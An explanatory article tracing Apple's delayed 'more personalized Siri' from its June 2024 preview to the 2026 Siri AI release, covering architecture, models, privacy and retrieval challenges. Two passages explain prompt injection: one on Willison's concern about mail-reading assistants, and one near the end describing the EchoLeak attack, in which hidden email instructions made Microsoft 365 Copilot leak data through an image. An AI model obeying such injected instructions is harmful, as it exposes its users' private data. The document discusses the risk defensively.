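# Siri AI in 2026 compared with the Siri Apple promised in 2024

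## What Apple previewed in June 2024 and why it was delayed

Siri, which Apple introduced in 2011, is the voice assistant that answers spoken or typed requests on iPhones, iPads, Macs and other Apple devices. In June 2024 Apple previewed a far more capable version that would use information from the user's messages and mail, interpret what was on the screen, and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple said these abilities would arrive over the following year, but in March 2025 it announced a delay. It rebuilt the assistant on AI models that it developed with Google, and released it in September 2026 as Siri AI. The release is a beta, which anyone with a suitable device can use but Apple still considers unfinished.

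When Apple unveiled Siri AI in June 2026, Fortune (2026) described it as fulfilling improvements that Apple had first promised in 2024. Checking that claim requires identifying what Apple promised, because it announced a batch of Siri features on the same day in 2024 and shipped several of them roughly on schedule.

### Siri before the preview

The older Siri was mostly good for short commands. In Apple's *Keynote (ASL)*, the recorded presentation that opened its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC) in June 2024, the presenter Kelsey Peterson said that people made 1.5 billion voice requests to Siri every day, and described its job as getting everyday tasks done quickly. Adam Engst, who publishes the Apple newsletter TidBITS, wrote in March 2025 that he trusted Siri to switch lights, set timers, make reminders and play music, and that it sometimes failed even at these. The software developer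 Michael Tsai quoted him in *Apple Delays “More Personalized Siri” Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), a blog post that collects reactions to the delay.

Siri could store a few personal facts. A user could tell it who "Mom" was and then ask it to call her, but it could not find her flight in the user's email. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, explained why that is much harder in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*. The assistant has to read private mail, recognize that the question is about the current trip and not one from 2019, look up the flight's live status, and get all of it right every time, because someone may drive to the airport based on the answer.

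### What Apple promised, and for when

On June 10, 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its umbrella name for the AI models and features in its operating systems. Siri was one part of it, alongside writing aids, image generation and summaries of notifications. Three new abilities made up what Apple later called the "more personalized Siri":

- Personal context: Siri would find and use information in the user's own messages, mail, photos, files and calendar.
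- Onscreen awareness: Siri would understand what was on the display and act on it, for instance by saving an address from a text message to a contact card.
- Actions in and across apps: Siri would carry out hundreds of new actions inside Apple's apps and other companies' apps, and move material from one app to another.

In its press release that day, Apple (2024) described some Siri features in the present tense and others in the future tense, and this split almost exactly matches which ones were later delayed.

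| Siri feature | Wording in the June 2024 press release | State in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Following a user who stumbles over words; keeping context between requests | "can" | Released |
| Typing to Siri instead of speaking | "can" | Released |
| Help with using Apple devices | "can now" | Released |
| Passing questions to ChatGPT, with the user's permission | "can", due later in 2024 | Released |
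| Onscreen awareness | "will be able to" | Delayed |
| Actions in and across apps | "will be able to" | Delayed |
| Personal context | "will be able to" | Delayed |

A careful reader of the main text could therefore have told the two groups apart, but the picture captions described all three future abilities in the present tense. One caption read that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps", though no software available to Apple's customers could do this.

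The press release was also vague about dates. Apple Intelligence would come in beta that autumn, in US English, and "some features", which Apple didn't specify, would follow "over the course of the next year". The keynote was clearer. Peterson first showed Siri's new look, its better understanding of hesitant speech, typing to Siri, and device help, and said these would all be available as soon as people started using Apple Intelligence. She then said more features would roll out over the course of the next year. Apple later delayed everything she described after that.

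Gruber argued on Daring Fireball that Apple counts in software years, which run from one June conference to the next, so an update as late as iOS 18.5 or 18.6 would still have kept the promise to deliver within a year. Version 18 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, came out in autumn 2024, and Apple adds features to each version over the following months. Rumours had pointed to an earlier update, iOS 18.4, according to MacRumors' *Apple Delays Apple Intelligence Siri Features*.

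The features that did ship were useful but small. Users could double-tap the bottom of the screen and type a request. In principle, they could also describe a setting without knowing its name and get step-by-step instructions. Gruber tried this in March 2025 with a simple question about an Apple Intelligence feature and found that Siri could not name its own settings panels. For questions it could not answer, Siri could offer to ask OpenAI's ChatGPT and show the reply.

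### The delay, and the advertising that Apple withdrew

By then Apple had been using the missing features to sell phones for half a year. It promoted them again when it launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024, and it ran a television commercial based entirely on personal context, in which the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man she met at a café a couple of months earlier. Apple was also advertising other unreleased features that autumn, and Gruber thought even that was unusual for the company. But those features were already in test versions of the software or soon would be, and all of them had shipped by March.

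On Friday, March 7, 2025, Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy sent Gruber a statement about Siri. Apple said that in the past six months it had made Siri more conversational, added typing and product knowledge, and linked it to ChatGPT. It had also been working on a more personalized Siri, with more awareness of personal context and the ability to act within and across apps, but this was "going to take us longer than we thought". Apple now expected to roll these features out "in the coming year". The statement did not name onscreen awareness, but MacRumors and the other outlets that covered it correctly assumed that this feature was delayed too.

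Apple's phrase "the coming year" was ambiguous. MacRumors first took it to mean some time in the next twelve months, then added a Reuters report that it meant 2026. Gruber read it as the next software year and told readers they could count on the features arriving in the successor to iOS 18, but they missed that release too. Apple used the phrase again at its June 2025 conference and confirmed that it meant 2026 only when Gruber and other journalists asked.

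Apple pulled the Ramsey commercial from YouTube on the day of the statement, without comment. By March 11, MacRumors reported, it had removed mentions of the delayed Siri features from its web pages for iOS 18, iPadOS 18 and macOS Sequoia. Apple published no notice of its own about the delay, and Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, criticised it for leaving that to other outlets. Buyers of the iPhone 16 later sued over the advertising.

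Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple executives had called the delay "ugly" and "embarrassing" in a meeting with worried staff. Slashdot's *Leaked Apple Meeting Shows How Dire the Siri Situation Really Is* (2025) quotes Robby Walker, a senior director on the Siri team, defending the decision to hold the features back. He said they were "not quite ready to go to the general public", even though competitors might have launched them "in this state or worse".

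### Apple's two explanations

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave the first public explanation at WWDC in June 2025. On stage he said only that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). He gave more detail in an interview that week (Tom's Guide, *Apple WWDC Interview*), saying that Apple had planned two versions of the underlying architecture. The first, V1, was running shortly before the June 2024 conference, and Apple was highly confident that it could ship by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers then spent months getting V1 to work with more app actions and to search better. It improved but never reached the quality Apple thought its customers expected, which Federighi attributed to limits in the architecture that more time would not have removed. He said Apple realised this in the spring of 2025, then announced the delay and moved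 the work to V2.

Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, gave the second explanation to journalists in June 2026, after Apple had shown the finished product. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes him as saying that the first version his team built in 2025 was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri". It added tool calling, which lets a language model trigger functions in other software. "We had it working," Rockwell said, but it did not deliver the experience Apple wanted, so the team chose a second design and rebuilt Siri from the ground up on new models.

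Federighi and Rockwell both describe a first attempt on older foundations and a decision to start on new ones. Federighi says the first attempt was not good enough to release, while Rockwell says it worked but was too unambitious, which reflects better on Apple's product. They may be describing different software, since Federighi's V1 was running by June 2024 and Rockwell dates his first version to 2025. On why the features missed their date, Federighi's account deserves more weight because he gave it closer to the events, was more specific and conceded more. His account also agrees with what Walker told his staff in March.

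It is also unclear whether people now use the V2 of June 2025. Federighi said at the time that V2 was already working, but the Siri of 2026 runs on models that Apple based on Google's technology, under an agreement announced seven months after he spoke. At least part of the system must have changed again after June 2025.

TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* questioned whether Rockwell's explanation is satisfying, since a company with Apple's talent and experience, and plenty of rival models to study, might have known from the start what a real AI assistant would need. Federighi partly answered that in his interview. He said Apple announced the features when it did because "the world wanted a really complete picture" of its thinking on AI. Observers had independently reached much the same view. Jason Snell, of the site Six Colors, wrote in March 2025 that Apple had needed to show it had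 not missed out on the hottest subject in the industry. Gruber believed that without the excitement over generative AI, on Wall Street and elsewhere, Apple would have waited until 2025 to announce any of it.

### What outsiders suspected

Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about the security of language models for years, suspected that the cause was prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An assistant that reads all of a person's mail and can act in their apps is about the worst case, because a malicious message could reach private data and do something with it. Federico Viticci, the editor of MacStories, pointed out that people had already found ways to do this, on a small scale, to Apple's email summaries and to a test version of its writing tools.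 Gruber wondered whether Apple might never be able to ship the features. But prompt injection remains a guess about the cause of this delay. Neither Federighi nor Rockwell named security as a cause in the interviews quoted here, and Apple did eventually ship an assistant that reads mail and acts in apps.

Mark Gurman of Bloomberg had sources inside Apple, and his March 2025 reporting has proved more accurate. According to the excerpts in Tsai's collection, some people in Apple's AI division thought the company might scrap the delayed features and replace them with a system built from scratch. That is roughly what Rockwell described fifteen months later. Gurman also reported a worry that a working Siri would need more powerful on-device models than existing iPhones could comfortably run. That was partly right, since Apple's most capable on-device model requires newer hardware, but Siri AI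 itself runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the oldest phone that Apple named in 2024.

### Did the 2024 demonstration show working software?

Gruber's *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (2025) makes the sharpest argument against Apple over the delay. It concerns a segment of the 2024 keynote in which Peterson asks Siri when her mother's flight lands and then asks about their lunch plans. Gruber made the argument about a week after the delay and was angry with himself for not making it sooner.

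Gruber ranked announced features by how much access a company gives outsiders. At the first level, the company's employees demonstrate the feature live to journalists. At the second, journalists try it under supervision. At the third, the company releases it as a beta, and at the fourth, it ships. Every Apple Intelligence feature that had shipped by March 2025 had been at the first level in June 2024. At a small briefing, Gruber watched an Apple employee use the writing tools to make an email friendlier, and he asked whether the wording came out the same each time. The employee said no and ran it again, and a few words changed, as expected from a live language model rather than a recording.

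Nobody outside Apple saw a demonstration of the more personalized Siri. Apple did not show it to the press in June or September, or in March, when a live demonstration would have softened the news of the delay. Gruber put it at level zero. He called the segment a "concept video", meaning a film of a product that a company would like to make, and he called the features vaporware.

In June 2025, Federighi responded for Apple, telling Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* that "we were filming real working software", with a real large language model and real semantic search (search by meaning instead of by exact words). Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, denied that it was "demoware", software that exists only for the demonstration. Tsai, who quotes the exchange in *Apple’s Spin on AI and iPadOS Multitasking* (2025), thought it beside the point. Gruber had complained that Apple showed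 a packaged video instead of a live demonstration, and that complaint holds even if Apple had working software.

Gruber's reply, *Apple’s Spin on the Personalized Siri Apple Intelligence Reset* (2025), is the most informative document in the dispute, partly because he concedes some points. He rewatched the footage and found that it cuts from the iPhone to Peterson at every step, and that no single shot shows her making a request and the result appearing. People who had worked on Apple's presentations told him that its internal rules require a feature to be real and possible to film in one take, even if the final edit does not use that take. Several people in Apple's software engineering group told him they had not seen a build of iOS with the feature before the keynote, which they found strange because they would have expected access to one in their positions. Still, based on Federighi's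 statements and other things he had heard that week, Gruber accepted that "working code" existed in June 2024. He believed that it responded too slowly for Apple to show it in one take, and that V1 eventually worked, but unreliably and with no way to make it reliable.

Apple's transcript of the keynote slightly supports his reading of the film. When Peterson asks about the weather at Muir Woods earlier in the presentation, the transcript includes Siri's spoken answer. In the flight segment, she asks three questions and Siri has no lines; instead, she describes what it does. This isn't strong evidence, since her example of device help has no spoken answer either, and that feature shipped. She did introduce the flight segment as a "demo", and she described what Siri does with the flight and the lunch plans in the present tense, although she opened the segment by talking about how powerful Siri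 "will be".

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Both accept that some code ran in June 2024 and that it was not fit to release. Only Apple could settle how often it gave a right answer and how quickly, and it hasn't done so. Federighi declined to demonstrate either version in 2025. In Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features*, Heer argues that it makes no difference to a user whether software works only for one filmed demonstration or works so badly that it might as well not work at all. He suspected that Apple was speaking mainly to reassure shareholders and defend itself against claims of false advertising. He seems right about users, but the question does bear on Apple's honesty. Apple misled its customers from the start if it filmed a mock-up, but misjudged its schedule if it filmed a slow prototype that it expected to fix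 by December. The evidence favours the slow prototype for June 2024. The commercials that autumn are harder to excuse, because Apple had by then spent months working on V1 and still would not show it to anyone.

### From the Google agreement to the release

- January 12, 2026: Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. In their joint statement, which Google (2026) published, they said that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, and that a more personalized Siri would come that year.
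- February 11, 2026: Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that Apple had planned the new abilities for iOS 26.4 in March and was now working to spread them over later versions, possibly as late as iOS 27 in September. Siri did not always process requests properly, or took too long over them, according to a passage of Bloomberg's reporting that M.G. Siegler quotes. The March date was an internal target that Apple had never announced. Apple told CNBC that Siri was still on track for 2026, as Matthew Cassinelli's blog noted.
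- June 8, 2026: Apple (2026) announced Siri AI at WWDC and gave developers a test version the same day, for every platform except the Apple Watch, which was to follow.
- September 14, 2026: Apple (2026) began releasing Siri AI to users as a beta, in English, with iOS 27 and its other new operating systems. This was two years and three months after the preview.
- October 26, 2026: Apple made Siri AI available in more languages.

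## How Siri handles a request: the 2024 and 2026 designs

Siri AI largely follows the plan Apple described to developers in June 2024. In both designs, Siri searches an index of the user's content on the device, passes the results and the request to a language model, and picks from a catalogue of app actions if the request calls for one. After the first version fell short, Apple replaced the models and rebuilt the software that connects them to the rest of the system.

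### The 2024 design

Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2024), a technical talk for developers on the day of the keynote, covers the first design in some detail. It had four main parts:

- The semantic index organised the user's photos, messages, files and calendar events on the device, so that Siri could search them by meaning.
- The App Intents toolbox held the actions that apps had made available, which Siri could start for the user.
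- The on-device model was a language model small enough to run on a phone.
- Private Cloud Compute (PCC) was a set of Apple servers that ran larger models for harder requests.

For each request, Apple Intelligence would choose between on-device and PCC processing, look up relevant personal content in the index, and use the toolbox to carry out any action.

Apple's engineers worked hardest on making the on-device model small. It had about 3 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Apple compressed these from 16 bits each to an average of under 4 bits, which cut their memory use from 6 gigabytes to less than 1.5. It also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that the device swaps in for jobs such as summarising or proofreading. With the right adapter, a small model can do one job well even if it is mediocre at most others.

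Apple said in the same talk that the larger models would process personal information, so it wanted the servers to protect data about as well as a phone does. It built them with its own chips and a stripped-down operating system based on iOS, leaving out permanent data storage and the remote login tools administrators normally use. Before sending anything, the user's device cryptographically checks which software a server is running, a step called attestation. It then encrypts the request so only the selected servers can read it.

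### The 2026 design

TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026) reports on a talk Apple's engineers gave a few hours after the June 2026 keynote. Speech recognition first turns the spoken request into text. The system orchestrator then builds a prompt (the text and other material that a model receives) and decides whether to run it on the device or on a PCC server.

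The orchestrator can draw on several sources for the prompt, including the Spotlight index, which is named after Apple's search feature and still sometimes called the semantic index. In Apple's *Keynote* (2026), Stacey Ford said that the company had rebuilt this index to cover more of the user's content. A device indexes its existing content after the update and adds new items almost immediately. Apple also gave Mail a new ranking system, so the right email is more likely to come first even if it is months old. Apple presented these changes as improvements to ordinary search, but they probably matter at least as much for Siri, which cannot answer from an email that the search fails to find.

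The App Toolbox finds actions in the user's apps that could serve the request, provided the developers have declared them. The orchestrator can also use what is on the screen and fetch information from the web for questions about current events.

| Part | 2024 design | 2026 design | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A step within Apple Intelligence | System orchestrator | Same role; Apple calls the orchestrator new |
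| Search of the user's content | Semantic index | Spotlight index | Same role, rebuilt |
| App actions | App Intents toolbox | App Toolbox | Same role |
| Screen content | Text in apps that use Apple's standard text system | Text, images, and items that developers have labelled | Same role, wider reach |
| On-device models | One, with about 3 billion parameters | A new 3-billion model, plus a 20-billion model on newer devices | Replaced |
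| Server models | Apple's own | Three, built with Google | Replaced |
| Servers | Apple chips in Apple's data centres | The same, plus Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Extended |

A diagram Federighi showed at the engineers' talk divides the system in a similar way. According to TechRadar, the diagram used one colour for parts Apple built alone and another for parts it developed with Google. Every model was in the second group, while the parts Apple built alone were mostly in the layers above the models. So Apple largely kept its own plan for connecting an assistant to a phone and went to Google for help with the models. The diagrams don't show how much of the 2024 code survived, but Rockwell's remark that his team rebuilt Siri "from the ground up" suggests little did.

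### One request, step by step

When Apple announced Siri AI, one of its examples was finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Suppose a user asks, "What's the confirmation number for my hotel in Lisbon?" From Apple's descriptions, the request goes roughly like this:

1. The device has already added the hotel's email to the Spotlight index, either when it arrived or after the update to iOS 27.
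2. Speech recognition turns the question into text. A typed question skips this step.
3. The orchestrator searches the index for content about a hotel booking in Lisbon. It may find the confirmation, a later reminder from the hotel, and perhaps an email about an earlier stay.
4. It builds a prompt from the question and the relevant text of one or more of these emails. The rest of the mailbox stays out, because Apple designed the system to pick out only the data that the model needs.
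5. It chooses a model. A short question about one email looks easy enough for an on-device model, but Apple does not promise to keep such requests on the device. If the orchestrator chooses a server, the device encrypts the prompt, including the text from the email, and sends it to PCC.
6. The model writes an answer containing the number, and Siri shows or speaks it. Siri may also show the email itself, as it did with a family member's text message in the keynote.

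This request changes nothing, so Siri doesn't need an app action. If the user then asks to text the number to a friend, the orchestrator must also use the App Toolbox to find an action that sends messages.

Apple has described these parts in general terms, and some of the order above is an inference. The orchestrator may run the search before it calls a model, or the model may trigger a search and receive the results, possibly several times. Either way, the email text ends up in the prompt. Apple's announcements also don't specify when a request goes to a server.

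A demonstration in Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026) shows why Siri needs a model as well as a search. The presenter asks who is coming to origami night, and Siri uses messages in a sample app to reply that four named people are discussing it. When she then asks what Richard is bringing, Siri understands that she means the same evening and answers that he is thinking of bringing pizza. A search engine would have returned a list of messages to read. Siri's first answer does not quite address the question, however, since people who discuss an event may not come to it.

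The hotel request could fail because the search misses the email, in which case a better model would not help. The model could also copy the wrong number from the email, since a booking email can also contain a phone number, a price and a loyalty account number.

### The 2026 models

Apple calls the new models the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, or AFM 3, and lists five of them.

| Model | Where it runs | Size | Main use |
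|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters | General on-device tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Text, images and speech, including Siri's new voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple chips in PCC | Undisclosed | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple chips in PCC | Undisclosed | Making and editing images |
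| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, as part of PCC | Undisclosed | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

AFM 3 Core is about the same size as its predecessor, which has roughly 3 billion parameters according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the previous generation. Both models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). AFM 3 Core Advanced is sparse, so it uses only a small share of its parameters at a time.

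A mixture of experts, the usual kind of sparse model, has many of its weights divided into groups called experts and uses a few of them for each token. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. Apple's model instead chooses experts once for the whole prompt. A small part of the model selects them based on the request, and the device copies them from flash storage, where it keeps the full model, into working memory alongside shared experts that are always active. In the engineers' talk, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the model keeps the same experts for the entire request. According to Apple's written account, however, the model reselects experts from time to time as it writes a long answer.

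Some arithmetic shows how much memory this saves. Apple hasn't said how many bits it uses per weight in the new models, so assume 4 bits, or half a byte:

- All 20 billion weights: 20 billion × 0.5 bytes = 10 GB
- 1 billion active weights: 1 billion × 0.5 bytes = 0.5 GB
- 4 billion active weights: 4 billion × 0.5 bytes = 2 GB
- A dense model with 3 billion weights: 3 billion × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 GB

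Loading the full model would take up most of the memory in a device with 12 GB, the minimum Apple sets for iPads and Macs that run it. The active part needs about as much memory as the old 3-billion-parameter model. Compressing the weights to 2 bits each, as Apple did with that older model in 2025, would halve all of these figures. They also exclude the memory needed for the conversation itself.

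The same method shows why Apple selects experts so rarely. If flash storage delivers 2 GB a second (a round number for illustration), loading 1 GB of experts takes half a second. Users might accept that delay once, but repeating it for every token would add 50 seconds to a 100-token answer.

The evidence on quality comes mostly from Apple. Its in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Core to the 2025 on-device model on 45.6% of text prompts, preferred the older model on 23.3%, and had no preference on nearly a third. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the previous server model by a wider margin, 64.7% to 8.7%. Overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10% higher for Cloud Pro than for Cloud. Apple gave speech and dictation results for Core Advanced but none for answering questions, so there is little evidence of how well it would handle the hotel request.

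None of these comparisons includes another company's model. Welch (2026), in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, reports that Subramanya told journalists Cloud Pro's quality was "similar" to that of Google's frontier Gemini models. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, judged Apple's models "subpar" next to the competition for anything beyond a simple factual question, and far behind the frontier on benchmarks. Viticci's view is the better guide because it rests on a summer of using the beta, while Subramanya gave no figures. But Viticci also thought that Siri had an advantage no competitor could match, because it is built into the device, has the user's personal context and can act in the apps people already use. That advantage matters for the hotel request, which depends more on access to the right email than on frontier-level reasoning.

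### What Gemini contributes

Siri AI doesn't send requests to the Gemini app or to the models that Google offers its own customers. In June, Federighi said, as quoted by Welch, that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", and he told the audience at the engineers' talk that Apple uses no part of the Google assistant either.

Google's role was mainly in how Apple made its models. Apple usually says it built them with Google by "leveraging the technologies" behind Gemini, which is vague. Subramanya was more specific. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a DeepLearning.AI article, quotes him as calling the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini" and describes the whole family as distilled from Gemini models that Apple has not named. In distillation, engineers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the new model picks up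 some of its abilities, often at a much smaller size. That would explain how a model that fits on a phone could benefit from Gemini.

Viticci gave a similar account in MacStories in June, writing that Apple had trained the cloud models on proprietary data and then refined them with data from Google's frontier models. He also guessed which version of Gemini was behind each model, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash for Cloud Pro, but he presented this as inference.

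Bloomberg's reporting suggests a closer relationship between Apple's models and Gemini. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Bloomberg reported that Apple's largest model came from a specialised version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which Google licenses to Apple for about $1 billion a year. This may fit Subramanya's description if Apple used the licensed model as the teacher. Alternatively, Cloud Pro may have started from Gemini's own weights, with Apple distilling only the smaller models. Apple says that all five models shared "a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but it does not say whether that foundation began as a Gemini model.

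Google also supplies computing power. Apple did much of the initial training on cloud TPUs, Google's AI chips, and runs Cloud Pro in Google's data centres. So some Siri requests may reach machines that Google hosts, even though no Gemini product answers them.

### Which data stays on the device

The Spotlight index stays on the phone, but some of the personal data Siri finds in it may not. In its June announcement, Apple said that the index and the App Toolbox "work entirely on device". The same paragraph also covers personal data in requests that PCC handles, so Apple evidently expected some personal data to reach the servers. Some reviewers say that personal context never leaves the phone, which is too strong.

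Apple's privacy page dated September 14, 2026, the day of the release, is consistent with this. According to the page, models run entirely on the device "in many cases", and the device can send a request to PCC when it needs more computing power. The page makes no exception for requests that contain text from an email or a message.

In one keynote demo, Siri probably sent the contents of a personal message to a server. The presenter, Justin Titi, asked Siri to plan a World Cup party, find a dessert that his daughter had mentioned in a message, and put everything into one menu. Apple says that Siri uses Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers, to write answers based on the web. The daughter's message would have gone there too, unless Siri switched to an on-device model for the menu.

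Different kinds of data therefore travel different distances:

- The complete Spotlight index and the App Toolbox stay on the device.
- Text that Siri retrieves from the index may stay there or go to PCC as part of a prompt.
- Photos that a user asks about through the Siri mode in the Camera app go to PCC, where Apple runs the image understanding for that feature.
- Conversations in the Siri app sync between the user's devices through iCloud. A hotel number that Siri found without a server can still leave the phone this way.
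- Apple may collect the approximate size of a PCC request and its response, the feature involved and the time it took, but not the content. It says it does not link this information to the user's account.

Users can check whether Siri sent a request to PCC. They can turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report under Privacy & Security in Settings, ask Siri for the hotel number, and then export a file that lists the requests the device sent to PCC. The file may miss recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily off, but it is still better evidence than a reviewer's general statement, because whether Siri uses PCC may depend on the device and the question.

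In some apps, Apple asks for permission before it sends data to Google Cloud. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* describes this prompt for shape-generation tools in Apple's office apps and for similar features in Freeform, Apple's whiteboard app. The article does not mention a prompt for Siri.

The older Siri had looser privacy rules, which may account for some of the confusion. Apple said in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a page dated February 2026, that it stored transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years under a random identifier, and that devices might also send it the names of contacts and installed apps. CyberScoop (2025) reported that the security firm Lumia Security had found Siri sending the content of dictated messages, including WhatsApp messages, to Apple servers outside PCC even when the task did not require it. The page and the research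 predate Siri AI. Federighi said in June 2026 that requests to the new system are "never stored".

### What outside experts can verify

Apple wants people to be able to check PCC without trusting the company. It publishes the server software, and Apple devices send requests only to servers that can prove they run software Apple has signed and publicly logged. Researchers can study that software for ways it could store or leak data, and Apple pays them for flaws they find.

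At least one researcher has found a serious flaw in PCC. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Drinor describes a path traversal bug, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program should be using. Apple awarded him $150,000. The award shows that outsiders examine the system and that Apple takes their reports seriously, but the published design had not prevented the bug. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that ordinary consumers often can't inspect code themselves, though publishing it at least helps others test Apple's claims.

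Google's data centres make verification harder, because Apple no longer controls the building or designs all the chips. In Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its security team says that the same five requirements apply there:

- Servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
- Technical measures enforce the promises, so that they do not depend on company policy.
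- No administrator has special access that could expose user data.
- An attacker cannot single out one user's requests without attacking the system broadly.
- Researchers can confirm that the servers run the published software.

To meet them, Apple combines security features in Nvidia's graphics chips, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip. Nvidia and Intel both sell confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated even from the operator of the machine. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent vendors of what software is running, so a flaw in one company's security chip should not be enough to fool a user's device.

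Google and Nvidia have confirmed the arrangement. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two engineers at Google, wrote that the platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency, and Nvidia said the chips are from its Blackwell generation. Both companies are Apple's business partners, so their statements are not independent reviews.

In June, Apple promised to publish all the software for the Google-hosted servers and to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. It also said these servers would get their full protections only gradually over the summer. Scientific American concluded that month that confidence in the servers' security still depended largely on Apple's word. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple planned to release an updated security guide later in the year and had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it was using. The promised access is substantial,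 but the case for trusting Apple's own servers is stronger because researchers have had much longer to study them.

PCC can keep outsiders from reading a prompt, but even perfect servers couldn't prevent prompt injection, in which text in the prompt contains instructions that are unsafe for the model to follow. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, by hiding instructions in a single email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something unrelated, Copilot followed the instructions and leaked private data through an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Siri faces the same kind of risk in the hotel request. Anyone can send the user an email that mentions a hotel in Lisbon, and if the search selects that email, its text enters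 the prompt along with the user's question.

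## Finding details in messages, email and photos

In 2024 Apple promised that Siri would use personal context to answer questions like "When is Mom's flight landing?", a harder task than looking up a hotel confirmation number. Reviewers of iOS 27 found Siri AI good at retrieving recent details from Apple's own apps, but less reliable with older material and with people in photos. It often could not search other companies' apps. Most of the detailed results come from the June to August 2026 betas, not the version Apple released in September.

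### The requests of 2024 and 2026

The table pairs five requests from Apple's 2024 announcements with the closest examples Apple gave in 2026.

| 2024 request | Closest 2026 request | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's book recommendations, from Messages and Mail | A restaurant that a friend recommended in a message | Same task |
| Lunch plans with Mom | "That dessert Maria mentioned recently" | Nearly the same task |
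| "When is Mom's flight landing?" | A hotel confirmation number from an old email | Easier in 2026, with no live data to look up |
| "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" | The trailhead a friend suggested, asked while driving | Easier in 2026, with nothing to play |
| "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia" | Photos with friends and family from a recent trip | Similar search, but nothing to send |

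The restaurant, hotel and photo requests are from Apple's June 2026 announcement, and the trailhead request is from Apple's website in November. The dessert, coconut cookies, is from the World Cup party in the 2026 keynote, as AARP recounts.

Even the closest pairs differ a little. Finding a list of books is harder than finding one restaurant, because Siri has to find every recommendation and the user may not notice a missing one. Lunch plans, unlike a dessert that someone mentioned once, can change several times in a conversation, so Siri has to find the latest version.

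The flight and podcast requests were the most ambitious of 2024 because Siri had to act on the message after finding it. Apple said Siri would check the flight details against real-time tracking, and would play the episode Jamie recommended even if the user had forgotten whether the recommendation came by text or email. None of the three examples of personal context in the June 2026 announcement includes a similar second step.

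The party menu combined a private message with web results, but those were separate searches, so a mistake about the dessert would not have affected the rest of the menu. In the flight request, the live lookup depends on the flight number from the message, so a wrong number makes the whole answer wrong.

Apple's newer examples are harder in one respect, because they involve older items. On its website, Apple now says Siri can find a photo "from years ago" and an email buried in the inbox. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* suggests an even harder request, "Who did I have lunch with two Tuesdays ago?", which resembles the one in Apple's withdrawn commercial. Siri could answer only if the user had some record of the lunch, such as a calendar entry, and even that would show only the plan, not necessarily who came.

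Apple has also added Call Context, which works without a request. For example, when someone phones an airline, the iPhone can show the confirmation code from their email. This may be easier than answering a spoken question in one respect, because the number dialed already identifies the company.

### "When is Mom's flight landing?"

Suppose the user's mother is flying from Denver to Boston on Friday, changing planes in Chicago. In March she forwarded her booking, which lists two flights each way. On Thursday she texted that she had moved to a later flight from Chicago, number 1182. On Friday afternoon the user asks Siri when Mom's flight lands.

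1. Identify Mom. Siri has to connect the word with a person, and that person with a phone number and an email address. It may know the relationship already, or it may have to infer it from messages. This step can fail if the user has two people they call Mom, or if she sent the booking from an address that isn't on her contact card.
2. Find the email and the text. Siri needs both. If it finds only the March booking, it will give the landing time of a flight that she is no longer on. It could also pick up the booking for last year's visit, or find nothing because she wrote in an app that Siri can't search.
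3. Extract the flight number and date. The booking contains four flight numbers and the text contains a fifth, which is the right one. Siri could wrongly choose the first flight, which lands in Chicago, or one of the return flights. The text doesn't mention the date, so Siri has to take that from the booking.
4. Look up live flight data. Airlines often use the same flight number every day, so a search without the date may return yesterday's flight. Siri could also find the scheduled arrival time and miss a delay.
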